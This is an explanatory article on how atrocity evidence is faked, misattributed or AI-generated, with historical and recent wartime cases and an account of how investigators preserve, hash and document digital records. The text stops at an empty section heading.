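# Fabricated and altered evidence of atrocities, and how digital records are authenticated

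## Records of atrocities and what makes one authentic

Atrocities are killings, torture, rape and other grave acts of violence that armed forces, governments or armed groups commit against civilians and prisoners. International law treats them mainly as war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The people who order these acts rarely admit to them, so courts, United Nations inquiries, journalists, historians and relatives of the dead have to establish what happened from the records that survive.

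Records of atrocities include statements from survivors and bystanders, and photographs and phone videos of bodies, uniforms, vehicles and damage. Satellite images can show that a village was standing on one date and had been burnt by a later one. Intercepted calls may record a commander giving an order. Official documents, such as prison registers or death certificates, can link a killing to an institution, which film from the scene can rarely do. Authenticating a record means showing that it is what the person presenting it says it is.

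A growing share of this material comes from ordinary people. When recordings from their phones and other devices are used in legal proceedings, lawyers call them user-generated evidence. Lawyers referred to such evidence in South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, and UN human rights investigators depend on it, according to *Truth, Trust, and AI*, a Just Security article by researchers who work with the human rights organisation WITNESS.

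The dependence has practical causes. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, describes them. An international inquiry needs a legal and political decision before it can open, often long after the events. The state concerned may refuse investigators entry. Those who do get in may be unable to reach the site, or may endanger witnesses by interviewing them there. They generally lack police powers, and even a cooperative government can take a long time to pass evidence across a border. An investigator in another country can still find and copy a video on the day someone posts it.

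### Four questions about one file

The word "authentic" covers several claims that are easily confused. OHCHR notes that archivists call an item authentic if it has not changed since they collected it. Lawyers use the word more broadly. It is safer to ask four separate questions.

- **Is the file unchanged?** This concerns integrity, the property of not having changed since a given moment. A hash, a short string that a computer derives from the file, can settle the matter, but only from the moment at which somebody computed it.
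- **Does it come from the claimed source?** The answer lies in its provenance, the documented history of who made the record, with what, and what has happened to it since. Online this history often has a gap at the start. The person who posts a video may have received it in a private message, so OHCHR advises investigators to speak of the first copy they found online and not of the first copy.
- **Does it show the claimed event?** Here the place, the date and the people in the picture matter. Misattribution is the presentation of a genuine recording as showing a different event, place or time.
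- **Is the account built on it true?** An account goes beyond what a lens can take in: who the dead were, who killed them, on whose orders. No single file can establish all of that, and investigators need other evidence that agrees with it.

An invented case shows how a file can pass some of these tests and fail others. A channel on a messaging app carries forty seconds of video with the caption "Government soldiers shoot farmers at the Velin bridge, 3 May". An investigator downloads it on 4 May and computes its hash. A year later the hash is the same, so the copy has not changed, although someone may have cut the opening seconds before posting the video. The channel's owner claims to have filmed the scene from his own roof. The angle is wrong for his roof, and it emerges that a neighbour filmed the video and sent it to him, so his claim about the source is false. The bridge, the height of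 the river and the shadows fit the named place and date. Two survivors and a cemetery register establish that the dead men were farmers, but that the gunmen belonged to a militia at war with the government. The caption is therefore wrong about who did the shooting, which would matter most to a prosecutor.

If the same forty-second video came from another war, its hash would still match, but its caption would be false. If a news agency had blurred a child's face and added its logo, the copy would no longer match the original, but it would still be good evidence of the shooting. Social media platforms also often re-encode uploads and strip out the metadata, the stored details of time, place and device. A video that has passed through one of them has usually changed since it left the camera, even if nobody meant to deceive.

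### Accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine record

Anyone who judges a record can accept a fake or reject a genuine one, and the two errors harm different people. A fake that is accepted harms whoever it accuses and may push a public or a parliament towards war. If it is exposed, it discredits everyone who relied on it, including investigators whose other findings were sound. Just Security warns that a court that unknowingly relied on a deepfake would damage the legitimacy of the trial.

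When a court or an editor rejects a genuine record, this harms the victims and the people who took risks to document their treatment, and it helps the perpetrators. The existence of fakes makes genuine evidence easier to deny, an advantage lawyers call the liar's dividend. A small organisation may have to prove that every clip it films is genuine, which takes time and money and sometimes puts people at risk, while the accused need only say that the clip is fake. The Just Security article calls the likely result a form of "epistemic injustice", in which the people with the least power are also the least believed.

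General warnings that images may be false can make people doubt genuine footage, which harms those who hold it. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht of Swansea University, describes a study that gave participants feedback on how well they had told deepfakes from real videos. The feedback was meant to reduce overconfidence, and one version did lower confidence slightly. But accuracy did not improve, and participants became more likely to suspect that the videos they saw next were deepfakes.

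### The corpse factory and the incubators

Both errors are much older than AI, and a false story from the First World War shows how the first can lead to the second. By 1915 there were rumours that the German army boiled down its own dead for fat, which the Allied blockade had made scarce. In April 1917 what looked like documentary proof appeared. A Berlin newspaper, the *Lokal-Anzeiger*, printed a few lines by a reporter who had passed a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt* behind the front and noticed the smell. The word means a plant for processing carcasses, and *Kadaver* normally refers to dead animals. On 17 April *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* in London ran a far longer story, which had reached them through Belgian newspapers. In this version, trains carried dead soldiers to a forest factory that turned them into soap and oil.

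Readers wrote to *The Times* to question the translation. No eyewitness ever came forward. Lord Robert Cecil told the House of Commons on 30 April that the government knew only what the newspapers had printed, but that, in view of other German actions, there was "nothing incredible" in the charge. The Berlin article was genuine and the plant that the reporter had smelled existed, but the account that others built on them was wrong.

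Many later writers held that John Charteris, a British intelligence officer, had made the story up. *The New York Times* reported in 1925 that he had boasted of this in a speech, but he denied it when he returned to Britain. Historians now mostly trace the story to rumours among soldiers and civilians, which respectable newspapers then made look like fact. The German scholar Joachim Neander, who wrote a book on the affair, notes that the British government did not publicly concede that the story had no foundation until seven years after the fighting ended.

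In September 1942 a telegram known as the Sternbuch cable reported that the Germans were murdering about a hundred thousand Jews in Warsaw and making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. One reader of such reports, whom Neander quotes, wondered whether the horror was true and thought it much more likely than in the last war. But Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, objected that the reports were too much like the "grotesque lie" of the previous war. Neander judges that the old story made the news from Poland less credible and delayed action that might have saved many Jewish lives. Nobody can measure that effect, and disbelief was only one reason for Allied inaction. The soap story was a rumour that historians treat as a myth, but the mass murder was real. Officials who recognised the false detail had grounds for rejecting it, and some also rejected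 the reports of the killings.

In the Nayirah testimony of 1990, a live witness misled her audience. On 10 October, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl who gave only her first name told members of the US Congress that she had volunteered in a Kuwaiti hospital. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story many times. Amnesty International endorsed it in December and put the number of dead babies at more than 300. In January 1991, the Senate authorised the war by 52 votes to 47.

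In January 1992, after the war had ended, the journalist John R. MacArthur disclosed in *The New York Times* that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *How False Testimony and a Massive U.S. Propaganda Machine* (2018), MacArthur said that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had selected her as a persuasive witness. The firm's client was Citizens for a Free Kuwait, a committee that MERIP (1992) describes as a front for the ruling family. Hill & Knowlton denied knowingly producing false testimony, and Tom Lantos, who co-chaired the hearing, said he had withheld her surname to protect her family and friends.

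After the Iraqi army withdrew, John Martin of ABC News visited Kuwait's hospitals. According to MacArthur, none of the staff could cite one baby whom soldiers had pulled from an incubator and killed, though infants had died because many nurses and doctors fled. There were earlier reasons to doubt the story. A 1991 article in the London Review of Books reports that Aziz Abu-Hamad, who was researching Iraqi abuses for Middle East Watch, had found no credible eyewitness by mid-January, when the bombing began. Amnesty's main witness, a Red Crescent doctor paid by the ruling family, said he had buried 72 babies but could not know how they had died. A declared critic of Amnesty wrote the article, but Middle East Watch reached the same conclusion on the central point in its own published investigation, and Amnesty withdrew its support for the story.

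MacArthur thinks that the war's advocates could not have won support for it without the incubator story, but that remains an inference. Three senators voting the other way would have reversed the result, and several had cited the babies in their speeches, but they also had other reasons for their votes. The treatment of people who doubted the story is better established. Amnesty's US director suggested that they were in effect denying all of Iraq's abuses in Kuwait, although the London Review of Books critic had stressed that most of Amnesty's other charges had substance. A person can reject one record without denying the crimes around it, but people find that distinction hard to keep under the pressure of war.

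A forensic examination of the film of Nayirah's hearing would have found nothing wrong with it, because the camera recorded her testimony as she gave it. The weaknesses were that her identity was concealed and that nobody had checked her account at the hospital.

### What generative AI changes

Faked images are nearly as old as photography. Jenkins and colleagues note that in the 1860s somebody put Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of the politician John Calhoun, and that the first reported trial over photographic manipulation took place in 1869. The most recent development is synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that an AI model has wholly or partly generated. Deceptive synthetic media are popularly called "deepfakes", a word that came into use on Reddit in 2017.

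Generative AI has made fabrication cheaper, faster and possible for more people. Fabricating realistic footage of an event once took the money and expertise of a Hollywood studio, but generative tools can now do it for as little as $20 a month, according to Just Security. A user can generate the same invented scene from several angles, which matters because investigators have good reason to trust footage more when several cameras recorded the same event. A user can also remove an object from a real photograph or add false speech to a real video, leaving a record that is partly genuine and partly fabricated.

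Large numbers of fabricated items create further problems. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes a campaign in Venezuela that spread government propaganda through hundreds of videos with AI-generated newsreaders. It also discusses a warning from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, about "compositional deepfakes". In these, a forger makes several false items and dates them between real events, creating a history in which the real events seem to confirm the false ones. A checker who tests only whether each new item agrees with the last may find no inconsistencies.

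A real massacre happens in a particular place, in weather that somebody may have recorded, and its victims have names and relatives. A generated video of a massacre that never happened will lack these details, however realistic it looks. People can also deceive without AI, as the girl at the 1990 hearing did. Jenkins and colleagues find misattribution similarly troubling, and give the example of a video presented as showing the Israeli embassy in Bahrain on fire.

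The same researchers report on a mock trial from September 2023, in which jurors watched a real video of an airstrike in Yemen as evidence in a fictional criminal case. The jurors trusted the expert who vouched for the video and said little about deepfakes, but they hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it was not available to testify. Generated video was far cruder then, and jurors today might worry about it more.

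## Recognising the forms of fabrication

A false record of an atrocity is rarely false in every part. A genuine photograph may have the wrong caption, or actors may be wearing real uniforms. Most documented cases take one of seven forms: generated scenes of events that never happened, generated scenes of real events, edited pictures, misattributed pictures, staged or synthetic witnesses, forged documents, and false satellite images. One item can combine several forms.

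### Generated scenes of events that never happened

When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, expected the old and miscaptioned pictures that usually circulate on social media in the first hours of a crisis. According to its report *The First AI War*, it found none, because residents of Tehran were posting so much real footage. The fakes came after Iran fired missiles back. The X account of the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state, posted an aerial video of a city in rubble, captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly posts AI-generated scenes of destruction. X users attached a correction, but the newspaper left the post up. The Iranian outlets Fars News, Nour News and Shargh then ran a compilation of Tel Aviv "before and after" the war,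 nearly all of it AI-generated.

Fake pictures of wrecked Israeli F-35 jets circulated for longer. Iranian state television aired one in which the Star of David was in the wrong place and the grass around the crash was untouched. Officials kept claiming for weeks that Iran had shot down the jets, until state television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Other fakes favoured Israel, including a generated video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!"

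The TikTok account specialised in imaginary ruins, but the newspaper presented this one as news. People also shared a picture of a crater as proof of an Iranian strike on Israel, though it had appeared on an art account before the war began. In both cases the earliest copy was enough to expose the false claim.

Other generated scenes are used to accuse somebody of a crime. In late April 2026 a video spread on Telegram and X of a man in military uniform being tied to a car and dragged across a field, supposedly in revenge for a brother's conscription into the Ukrainian army. According to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake video of alleged "abuse" of military recruitment officer*, the clip was made with AI, and its logo belonged to a Russian Telegram channel that poses as a Ukrainian one. In June, Ukraine's state centre for countering disinformation accused Russian propagandists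 of presenting AI-generated photographs as proof of Ukrainian atrocities in Russia's Kursk region and in Mariupol, according to the Ukrainian news outlet UNN (2026). Both accusations come from a party to the war, since Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency. Outsiders can examine the images, but will find it much harder to check who made them.

### Generated scenes of events that did happen

In January 2026 the Iranian authorities killed thousands of people while suppressing protests. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how little of this anyone could photograph. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Contacts in Shiraz sent WITNESS pictures of blood on a pavement that show only the ground, because raising the phone higher risked being seen. A woman in Tehran watched crews wash blood from the streets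 of her neighbourhood and did not dare photograph them.

In April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator with a large following, posted a picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets on X and said it showed the January killings. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, exposed it as fake. *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, did the same and found that people had shared the picture thousands of times on X, Instagram and Threads. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, judged it likely to be AI-generated. A broom in the foreground merged into a hose, lines that should have met at one vanishing point did not, and the shop signs in an uncropped version made no sense. Full Fact could find no reliable source for the image, and no credible outlet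 had published it.

This form is awkward to expose because fact-checkers have to reject the picture without seeming to deny the killings. Full Fact said in a single sentence that the image was fake and the killings were real. Alimardani and Rigot think the fake still helped the Iranian government argue that all documentation of the January massacres was suspect and served foreign interests. They quote no official using this image, however, so its effect on belief in the killings remains a reasonable inference. They also think Yakoby was more concerned with justifying the war on Iran than with documenting Iranian suffering. Whoever made the image may have had a different purpose.

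### Edited pictures and sound

A small alteration to a genuine photograph can change the apparent scale of the event it shows. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March 2026, social media users shared a photograph of a huge blaze. The news agency AFP detected SynthID, a hidden watermark that marks the output of Google's AI tools, and found the original photograph, which somebody had exaggerated with AI (Al-Monitor, 2026). The fire was real, even though the shared image carried an AI watermark. People also alter real photographs unintentionally by sharpening them with AI.

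Editors have faced cruder versions of this trick before. Paul Melcher, who has worked in photo licensing for more than twenty years, recalls two cases in Kaptur's *A question of trust*. In 2006 the photographer Adnan Hajj thickened the smoke over Beirut by copying parts of it, and Reuters withdrew all 920 of his pictures. In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards hid a failed missile launch by adding a fourth missile to a photograph. Newspapers around the world printed it, but *The New York Times* exposed the alteration within a day.

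An edit can also target the victim of a crime or the person who documents it. During the war in Gaza, somebody edited a picture of an injured man to add a third leg, so that it would seem to prove that images of Palestinian victims were fake. A human rights defender from Tigray, in Ethiopia, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz, said that her opponents edited pictures and videos to fabricate evidence against her.

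A video's sound can be fake while its picture is real. In 2026 the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to urge Iranians to overthrow their government in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found the picture was real and the voice AI-generated. An enemy could use the same method to make a commander appear to order killings.

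### Genuine pictures with a false caption

In August 2017 a campaign by Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, amid reports of mass killing, rape and arson. The following year the army published its own account in a 117-page book, *Myanmar Politics and the Tatmadaw* (Tatmadaw is the military's official name). Much of the text came from an army information unit called "True News", which worked mostly through Facebook.

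Reuters published its findings on the book's photographs in *Fake photos in Myanmar army's "True News" book on the Rohingya crisis* (31 August 2018). One picture shows a man with a farming tool standing over two bodies. The book's caption attributed the killings to "Bengalis", the army's word for the Rohingya, which implies that they are illegal immigrants. The text said the dead were Buddhists whom Rohingya had murdered in the 1940s. Reuters established that the photograph came from Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971, when Pakistani troops killed hundreds of thousands of Bangladeshis. The book presented another picture, of men on a long march with bent backs, as Rohingya arriving under British rule. It was a colour photograph of refugees from Rwanda, taken in Tanzania in 1996 and converted to black and white. The book presented a third picture as Rohingya entering Myanmar by sea, but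 the people in it were leaving, according to The Hindu's *Myanmar Army uses 'fake images'*.

The book contained 80 images, most of them recent pictures of the army chief meeting visitors (Çelik, 2018, *Myanmar army apologises for mistaken photos in book on Rohingya crisis*). Only eight were presented as historical. Reuters showed that three of these were false and could not establish where the other five came from. The army apologised within days, but by then the book was on sale in Yangon, where a 69-year-old resident told Reuters that there was "no fake news" in it. His reason was that he had lived in Rakhine, the state the Rohingya had fled, and felt that he already knew what was happening there. His response is only weak evidence of how other readers saw the book.

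Misattribution persists even though fake images and video are now easy to generate. On 13 June 2025, Factnameh saw no recycled pictures on social media, but Iran's state broadcaster showed footage of missiles exploding over the sea that had no apparent connection to Iran. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, found this by searching for earlier copies of one frame. Nine months later, *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, reported old footage and AI-generated scenes circulating together.

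### Staged and synthetic witnesses

A staged video is a genuine recording of a performance. Two days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the investigative group Bellingcat exposed two such films. One claimed to show saboteurs attacking chlorine tanks, and the other the aftermath of a bomb that had supposedly killed civilians. In March 2023 a video circulated of men in what looked like Ukrainian uniforms, speaking Ukrainian and harassing a woman. Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) describes how online volunteers traced the footage to a road deep behind the front line, in territory that Russia controlled. The location showed that the video was staged, even though the performers had imitated Ukrainian uniforms and accents.

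Such films also spread among the people they slander. In one, a man with a Ukrainian flag on his sleeve appears to bury a handcuffed conscript alive in a cemetery. *Fake video by Russian propagandists*, from the Ukrainian fact-checking project Behind the News, complains that Ukrainians were sharing it. Many Ukrainians resent forced mobilisation, which may be why they found the film believable.

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russia-linked operation that specialises in false witnesses. Typically, someone poses on camera as a victim or whistleblower, and a website that imitates a local news outlet publishes the story. In September 2024, Microsoft attributed to the operation a video in which a young woman in a wheelchair accused Kamala Harris, then a candidate for US president, of hitting her with a car in 2011 and driving away. The story appeared on the website of a San Francisco television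 station that did not exist. The woman was an actor, so checking whether her face was real would not have exposed the fabrication.

Generative AI lets people fabricate footage without actors. In November 2025, viral clips showed tearful young Ukrainians on their way to the front, including a soldier who said he was 23 and did not want to die. *Fact check* (2025), by Germany's international broadcaster DW, established that the videos were AI-generated and pointed out that Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25, so viewers could have caught the error without analysing the images.

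Fabricators can also invent a witness to discredit real ones. Russian state media and social media accounts claimed that a woman named Olena Savelieva had died at the front, and that she had earlier appeared in Ukrainian television reports under three other names, including as a soldier and as a displaced person. They concluded that Ukraine hires actresses to invent stories of Russian aggression. According to Ukrinform's *Russia spreads fake news alleging Ukraine hires actresses for news reports*, AI generated the face in the obituary, and propagandists made the images and deepfakes of the "four women" and presented them as one person.

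### Forged documents

Savelieva's obituary was also a forged document, and most forgeries that circulate in wartime are about as modest, such as a notice or screenshot that appears to come from a known institution. Russian channels spread what looked like a Ukrainian regional news page about a soldier in Poltava whom a court had found guilty of abusing a 13-year-old boy. Ukrinform's *New Russian fakes about Ukrainian forces* identifies the real article behind it, on the site Regionews. The convicted man was a civilian from Kharkiv with no connection to the army, and the crime dated from the summer of 2022. The forgers had changed a few words in the headline to make him a soldier. Anyone who opened the original page could see the difference, but a screenshot doesn't link to it.

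Some forgeries are dangerous before anyone has time to examine them. In June 2025 Israel warned residents of Tehran to leave areas it was about to bomb. Alimardani and Rigot report that the warnings were often vague or inaccurate and that some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time, and people had minutes to decide whether a message was real. Alimardani and Rigot do not trace any death to a forged alert, which would be hard to do, but ignoring a real warning can be as dangerous as obeying a false one.

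### False satellite images

Satellite images are persuasive because they seem to come from a neutral instrument and few people know what an authentic one should look like. In March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, the *Tehran Times* posted a "before and after" pair that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar "completely destroyed". According to *Fake AI Satellite Imagery Spurs US-Iran War Disinformation* (2026), an AFP report carried by Channels TV, researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered copy of a Google Earth image from the previous year, showing a base in Bahrain. A row of parked cars stood in identical positions in both images. Another image, meant to show that Israeli and American jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft, carried meaningless coordinates and a SynthID watermark.

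Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, told Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that fabricated satellite images let state-aligned actors give official claims the appearance of proof. Accounts that imitate independent investigators have also spread them. The best way to expose them is with a genuine satellite image of the same place. After a real attack by militants, images circulated of the civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, and the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to show that they were false. This method depends on companies releasing their images. During the 2026 war, some restricted images of the Middle East, which Ganguly said significantly delayed verification.

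### The SalamPix affair

Most people encounter fakes on social media, but in early 2026 fakes also reached European newsrooms through picture agencies, which editors pay partly to screen them out. The pictures came from the Iranian agency SalamPix, which supplied Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them on to ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, and to the German picture services dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. From there they went to newspapers and broadcasters that had never dealt with SalamPix.

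The Belgian agency Belga raised the alarm. ANP examined the files' metadata and ran forensic tests, found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and in early March removed everything from the supplier, roughly 1,000 pictures of Iran. It also warned RTL Nieuws, a Dutch broadcaster's news service, which had published three AI-generated images on its website and in its app. *Der Spiegel*, a German weekly, then asked the forensics company Neuramancer to analyse five suspect pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that Neuramancer classified three as likely AI-generated, showing an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, the supreme leader Ali Khamenei with his son, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. Neuramancer found nothing suspect in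 the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls.

The 1,000 figure is therefore the size of a collection, and nobody has published a count of the fakes in it. Removing the whole collection was sensible, but it probably also took genuine photographs out of circulation.

Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *Fact check* what their employer, DW, found when it searched its archive. One picture showed a man in black with a gun, captioned as a member of the security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January 2026. His shoes did not match, part of his right hand was missing, and his shadow did not fit his body. In a street scene of a supposed missile strike, the writing on a wall and a car was not in any language. Garbled lettering is a useful clue, though it sometimes appears on real clothes and signs too. DW removed every SalamPix picture and added a correction to each article it had changed.

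Newsrooms had defensible reasons to trust these pictures. ANP receives about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW had been receiving an average of 140,000 a day since the start of the year. Nobody can examine that many, so agencies vet a supplier once and then accept what it sends. German courts have recognised this practice for some fifty years as *Agenturprivileg* (agency privilege). A publisher that takes ordinary care is not liable for false material from a recognised agency, unless it has concrete reason for doubt or the agency has withdrawn the item. Melcher observes that each organisation in such a chain vouches for the one before it. Once someone in the first organisation passed on false pictures, the later ones had little reason to check them.

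An Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, conceded that SalamPix had done sloppy work. A pro-government propaganda motive fits the pictures of the aircraft carrier and the leader, but not the one of Iranian security forces shooting protesters, which damages the government. Money is a plausible motive for that image, since agencies sell pictures and few photographers could work in Tehran that winter, but nobody has established who made it or why.

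Melcher is somewhat reassured that the agencies that had distributed the fakes also found and withdrew them. But DW found deformed hands, of the kind AI tools then produced, in a SalamPix picture supposedly taken at a protest in Mahabad in November 2022, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also found irregularities in older material. If those images entered the databases at the time, they went unnoticed for more than three years, which weakens his case. Picture agencies are also not the main route by which fakes reach the media. Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover surveyed 534 people across the industry in 2026 and found that 23.6 per cent of media outlets had published AI-generated content by mistake, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier.

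### How many fakes

The available figures for wartime fakes measure different things and cannot be added together. BBC Verify reported that the three most-viewed fake videos it had found from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran had together drawn more than 100 million views. A view may last only a second or come from someone who takes the video as a joke. One picture of a downed jet came from a parody account, and Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reported that users kept asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether it was real.

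Alimardani and Rigot report that journalists and fact-checkers called the volume of AI content in the 2026 war unprecedented, though this is an informed impression rather than a count. Even a single item's reach is hard to measure. The Reuters Institute reports almost a million views for the *Tehran Times* radar post, while AFP reports millions for the image as it spread in several languages, presumably because AFP included the copies.

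Alimardani and Rigot put the instances of AI-manipulated propaganda about Gaza, and of the denial that accompanies it, "in the hundreds", but do not explain how these were counted. They also mention such propaganda in Sudan after the civil war began in 2023, but give no number. Fewer fact-checkers work on Sudan than on Israel or Iran, so a short list of exposed fakes there may reflect how few people were looking. Many individual fakes about Ukraine have been exposed, a large share of them by Ukrainian state bodies. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 operations from August 2023 to March 2025 that it attributed to Storm-1516, but these included attacks on elections in Western countries as well as stories about the war.

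Governments have pointed to the fakes to support their own arguments. According to PolitiFact, President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both spoke of false footage of the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* on fire, and Hegseth accused Iran of using such images to lie to its own people. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral* reports that Trump also accused Western media of "close coordination" with Tehran, without giving evidence. The chair of the US broadcasting regulator threatened television stations with the loss of their licences over their war coverage.

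### Why people make and share them

Most of the fakes that investigators have traced were made as propaganda. Their makers blame a particular perpetrator, and the accusation suits whoever is circulating it. The Myanmar army blamed one side in all its captions, and the staged films of Ukrainian soldiers were equally one-sided. People who make fakes for an audience or for money instead follow whatever the public is already watching, whichever side it favours. Baig and Kietzmann note that some people circulate manipulated war pictures simply for clicks. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* found that the AI fakes of the 2026 war looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, whereas people usually film real combat at night and from far away.

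Fabrications made out of sympathy are the hardest to condemn. In May 2024 Instagram users shared an AI-generated picture of a vast tent camp with the words "All Eyes on Rafah" more than 40 million times. They wanted to draw attention to people in Gaza whom Israel was bombing, and few people can have mistaken the neat rows of tents for a photograph. Other sympathetic images show invented individuals, including victims of the Holocaust. After an American strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, false images of the victims and their graves circulated alongside authentic ones. Nobody has shown why people made them. Some may have been grieving and others may have wanted to discredit the grief, and their images could look the same on a phone screen.

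## Preserving a file and documenting who has handled it

Fact-checkers exposed many wartime fakes by finding an earlier copy of the same picture, which they could do only because somebody had kept one. Genuine evidence also disappears. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it has held a country responsible for that crime. According to WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026), the court also found that Myanmar had burned and bulldozed the sites of its crimes, in breach of a 2020 order to preserve the evidence. After such destruction, investigators may have little left but survivors' accounts, photographs, videos and satellite images. They therefore have to copy digital records early and document the copying well enough for a stranger to check it years later.

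### The order of work

OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol divides an online investigation into six phases: inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators often repeat the cycle several times, because what they learn in analysis leads them to search again. They should keep notes in every phase.

During the inquiry, investigators write down the question they want to answer, what they already know and what they are assuming. They then record their keywords, the search engines they used and how they reached each relevant item, though not every result. If they follow an account over time, they note why, who is watching it and how often. These notes help others see what a search probably missed. For example, women who share a male relative's phone may not post about sexual violence, so a search of social media will tend to understate it.

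Investigators make a preliminary assessment to decide whether to copy an item. They note why it seems relevant and link it to a place, date or incident. They also consider whether it looks reliable, whether the file could damage their systems and what legal duties they would take on by holding it. Copying everything would invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case. But if an item is likely to disappear, investigators should save the best version they have and look for a better one afterwards.

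OHCHR's minimum standard for collecting online evidence for court is to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Investigators should also save the video file, any metadata, the relevant comments and the uploader's details. They record who made the copy, the IP address and any false identity that person used, and the time on a synchronised clock, then compute a hash of the collected material.

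The web page that hosts a video can be as important to preserve as the video itself. In 2014 a Norwegian filmmaker's staged film of a boy rescuing a girl under gunfire appeared on YouTube. According to Articles of War's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, it attracted little attention until the uploaders added the title "Syrian Hero Boy" three months later. Dated captures of the page from before and after would reveal that change, which the video file alone would not.

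Preservation means keeping one copy untouched, which OHCHR calls the evidentiary copy, and doing all work on separate copies. The chain of custody is a chronological record of everyone who has held the item and what they did to it, including making working copies. OHCHR relays IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one copy in a different location. Disks decay, so staff should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of files. The International Criminal Court (ICC)'s technical protocol for digital evidence requires the chain of custody, the source's identity and the original author, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*.

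During verification, investigators examine the source, the file and what it shows. During analysis, they may translate a recording or convert it to another format, and they should log each step. OHCHR wants their final report to explain the methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and to state any gaps and uncertainties. If the case reaches court, the head of the investigation often has to testify about work that others did, perhaps many years earlier, and will depend on these records.

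### What a hash can show

A hash function treats the whole file as one long string of numbers. SHA-256, a widely used function, always produces a hash of 64 characters, whether the file contains one sentence or a feature film. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. Researchers can construct two different files with the same hash under older functions such as MD5, so OHCHR advises investigators to follow the currently accepted standard.

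In the invented example of the shooting at the Velin bridge, the investigator downloads the forty-second video on 4 May and computes a hash that begins 7b1e. Months later, somebody takes a copy and paints a government badge onto a gunman's sleeve in one of its 1,200 frames. The badge appears for a thirtieth of a second, and most viewers would miss it. But the altered copy's hash begins c05a and bears no resemblance to the first.

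The mismatch proves that the files differ but doesn't show where or why. Saving the video at a lower quality would also have changed the hash. To find the painted badge, an examiner has to compare the two versions frame by frame, which is possible only if someone has kept the original.

The custody log for the video might look like this:

| Date | Who | What they did | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
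| 4 May | Investigator | Downloaded the video and captured the page | 7b1e |
| 4 May | Investigator | Stored the evidentiary copy offline and made a working copy | 7b1e (both) |
| 20 June | Translator | Added subtitles to the working copy and saved a new file | 93d0 (new file) |
| 11 February | Archivist | Checked the evidentiary copy | 7b1e |

Both the log and the hash begin on 4 May. If somebody had generated the whole video with AI on 2 May, every log entry would still be true and the hash would still match. The same would have been true of the staged "Syrian Hero Boy" film. A sound chain of custody rebuts the accusation that investigators or intruders altered a file after collection, but it is not evidence of what happened to the file before then.

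### What platforms strip out and take down

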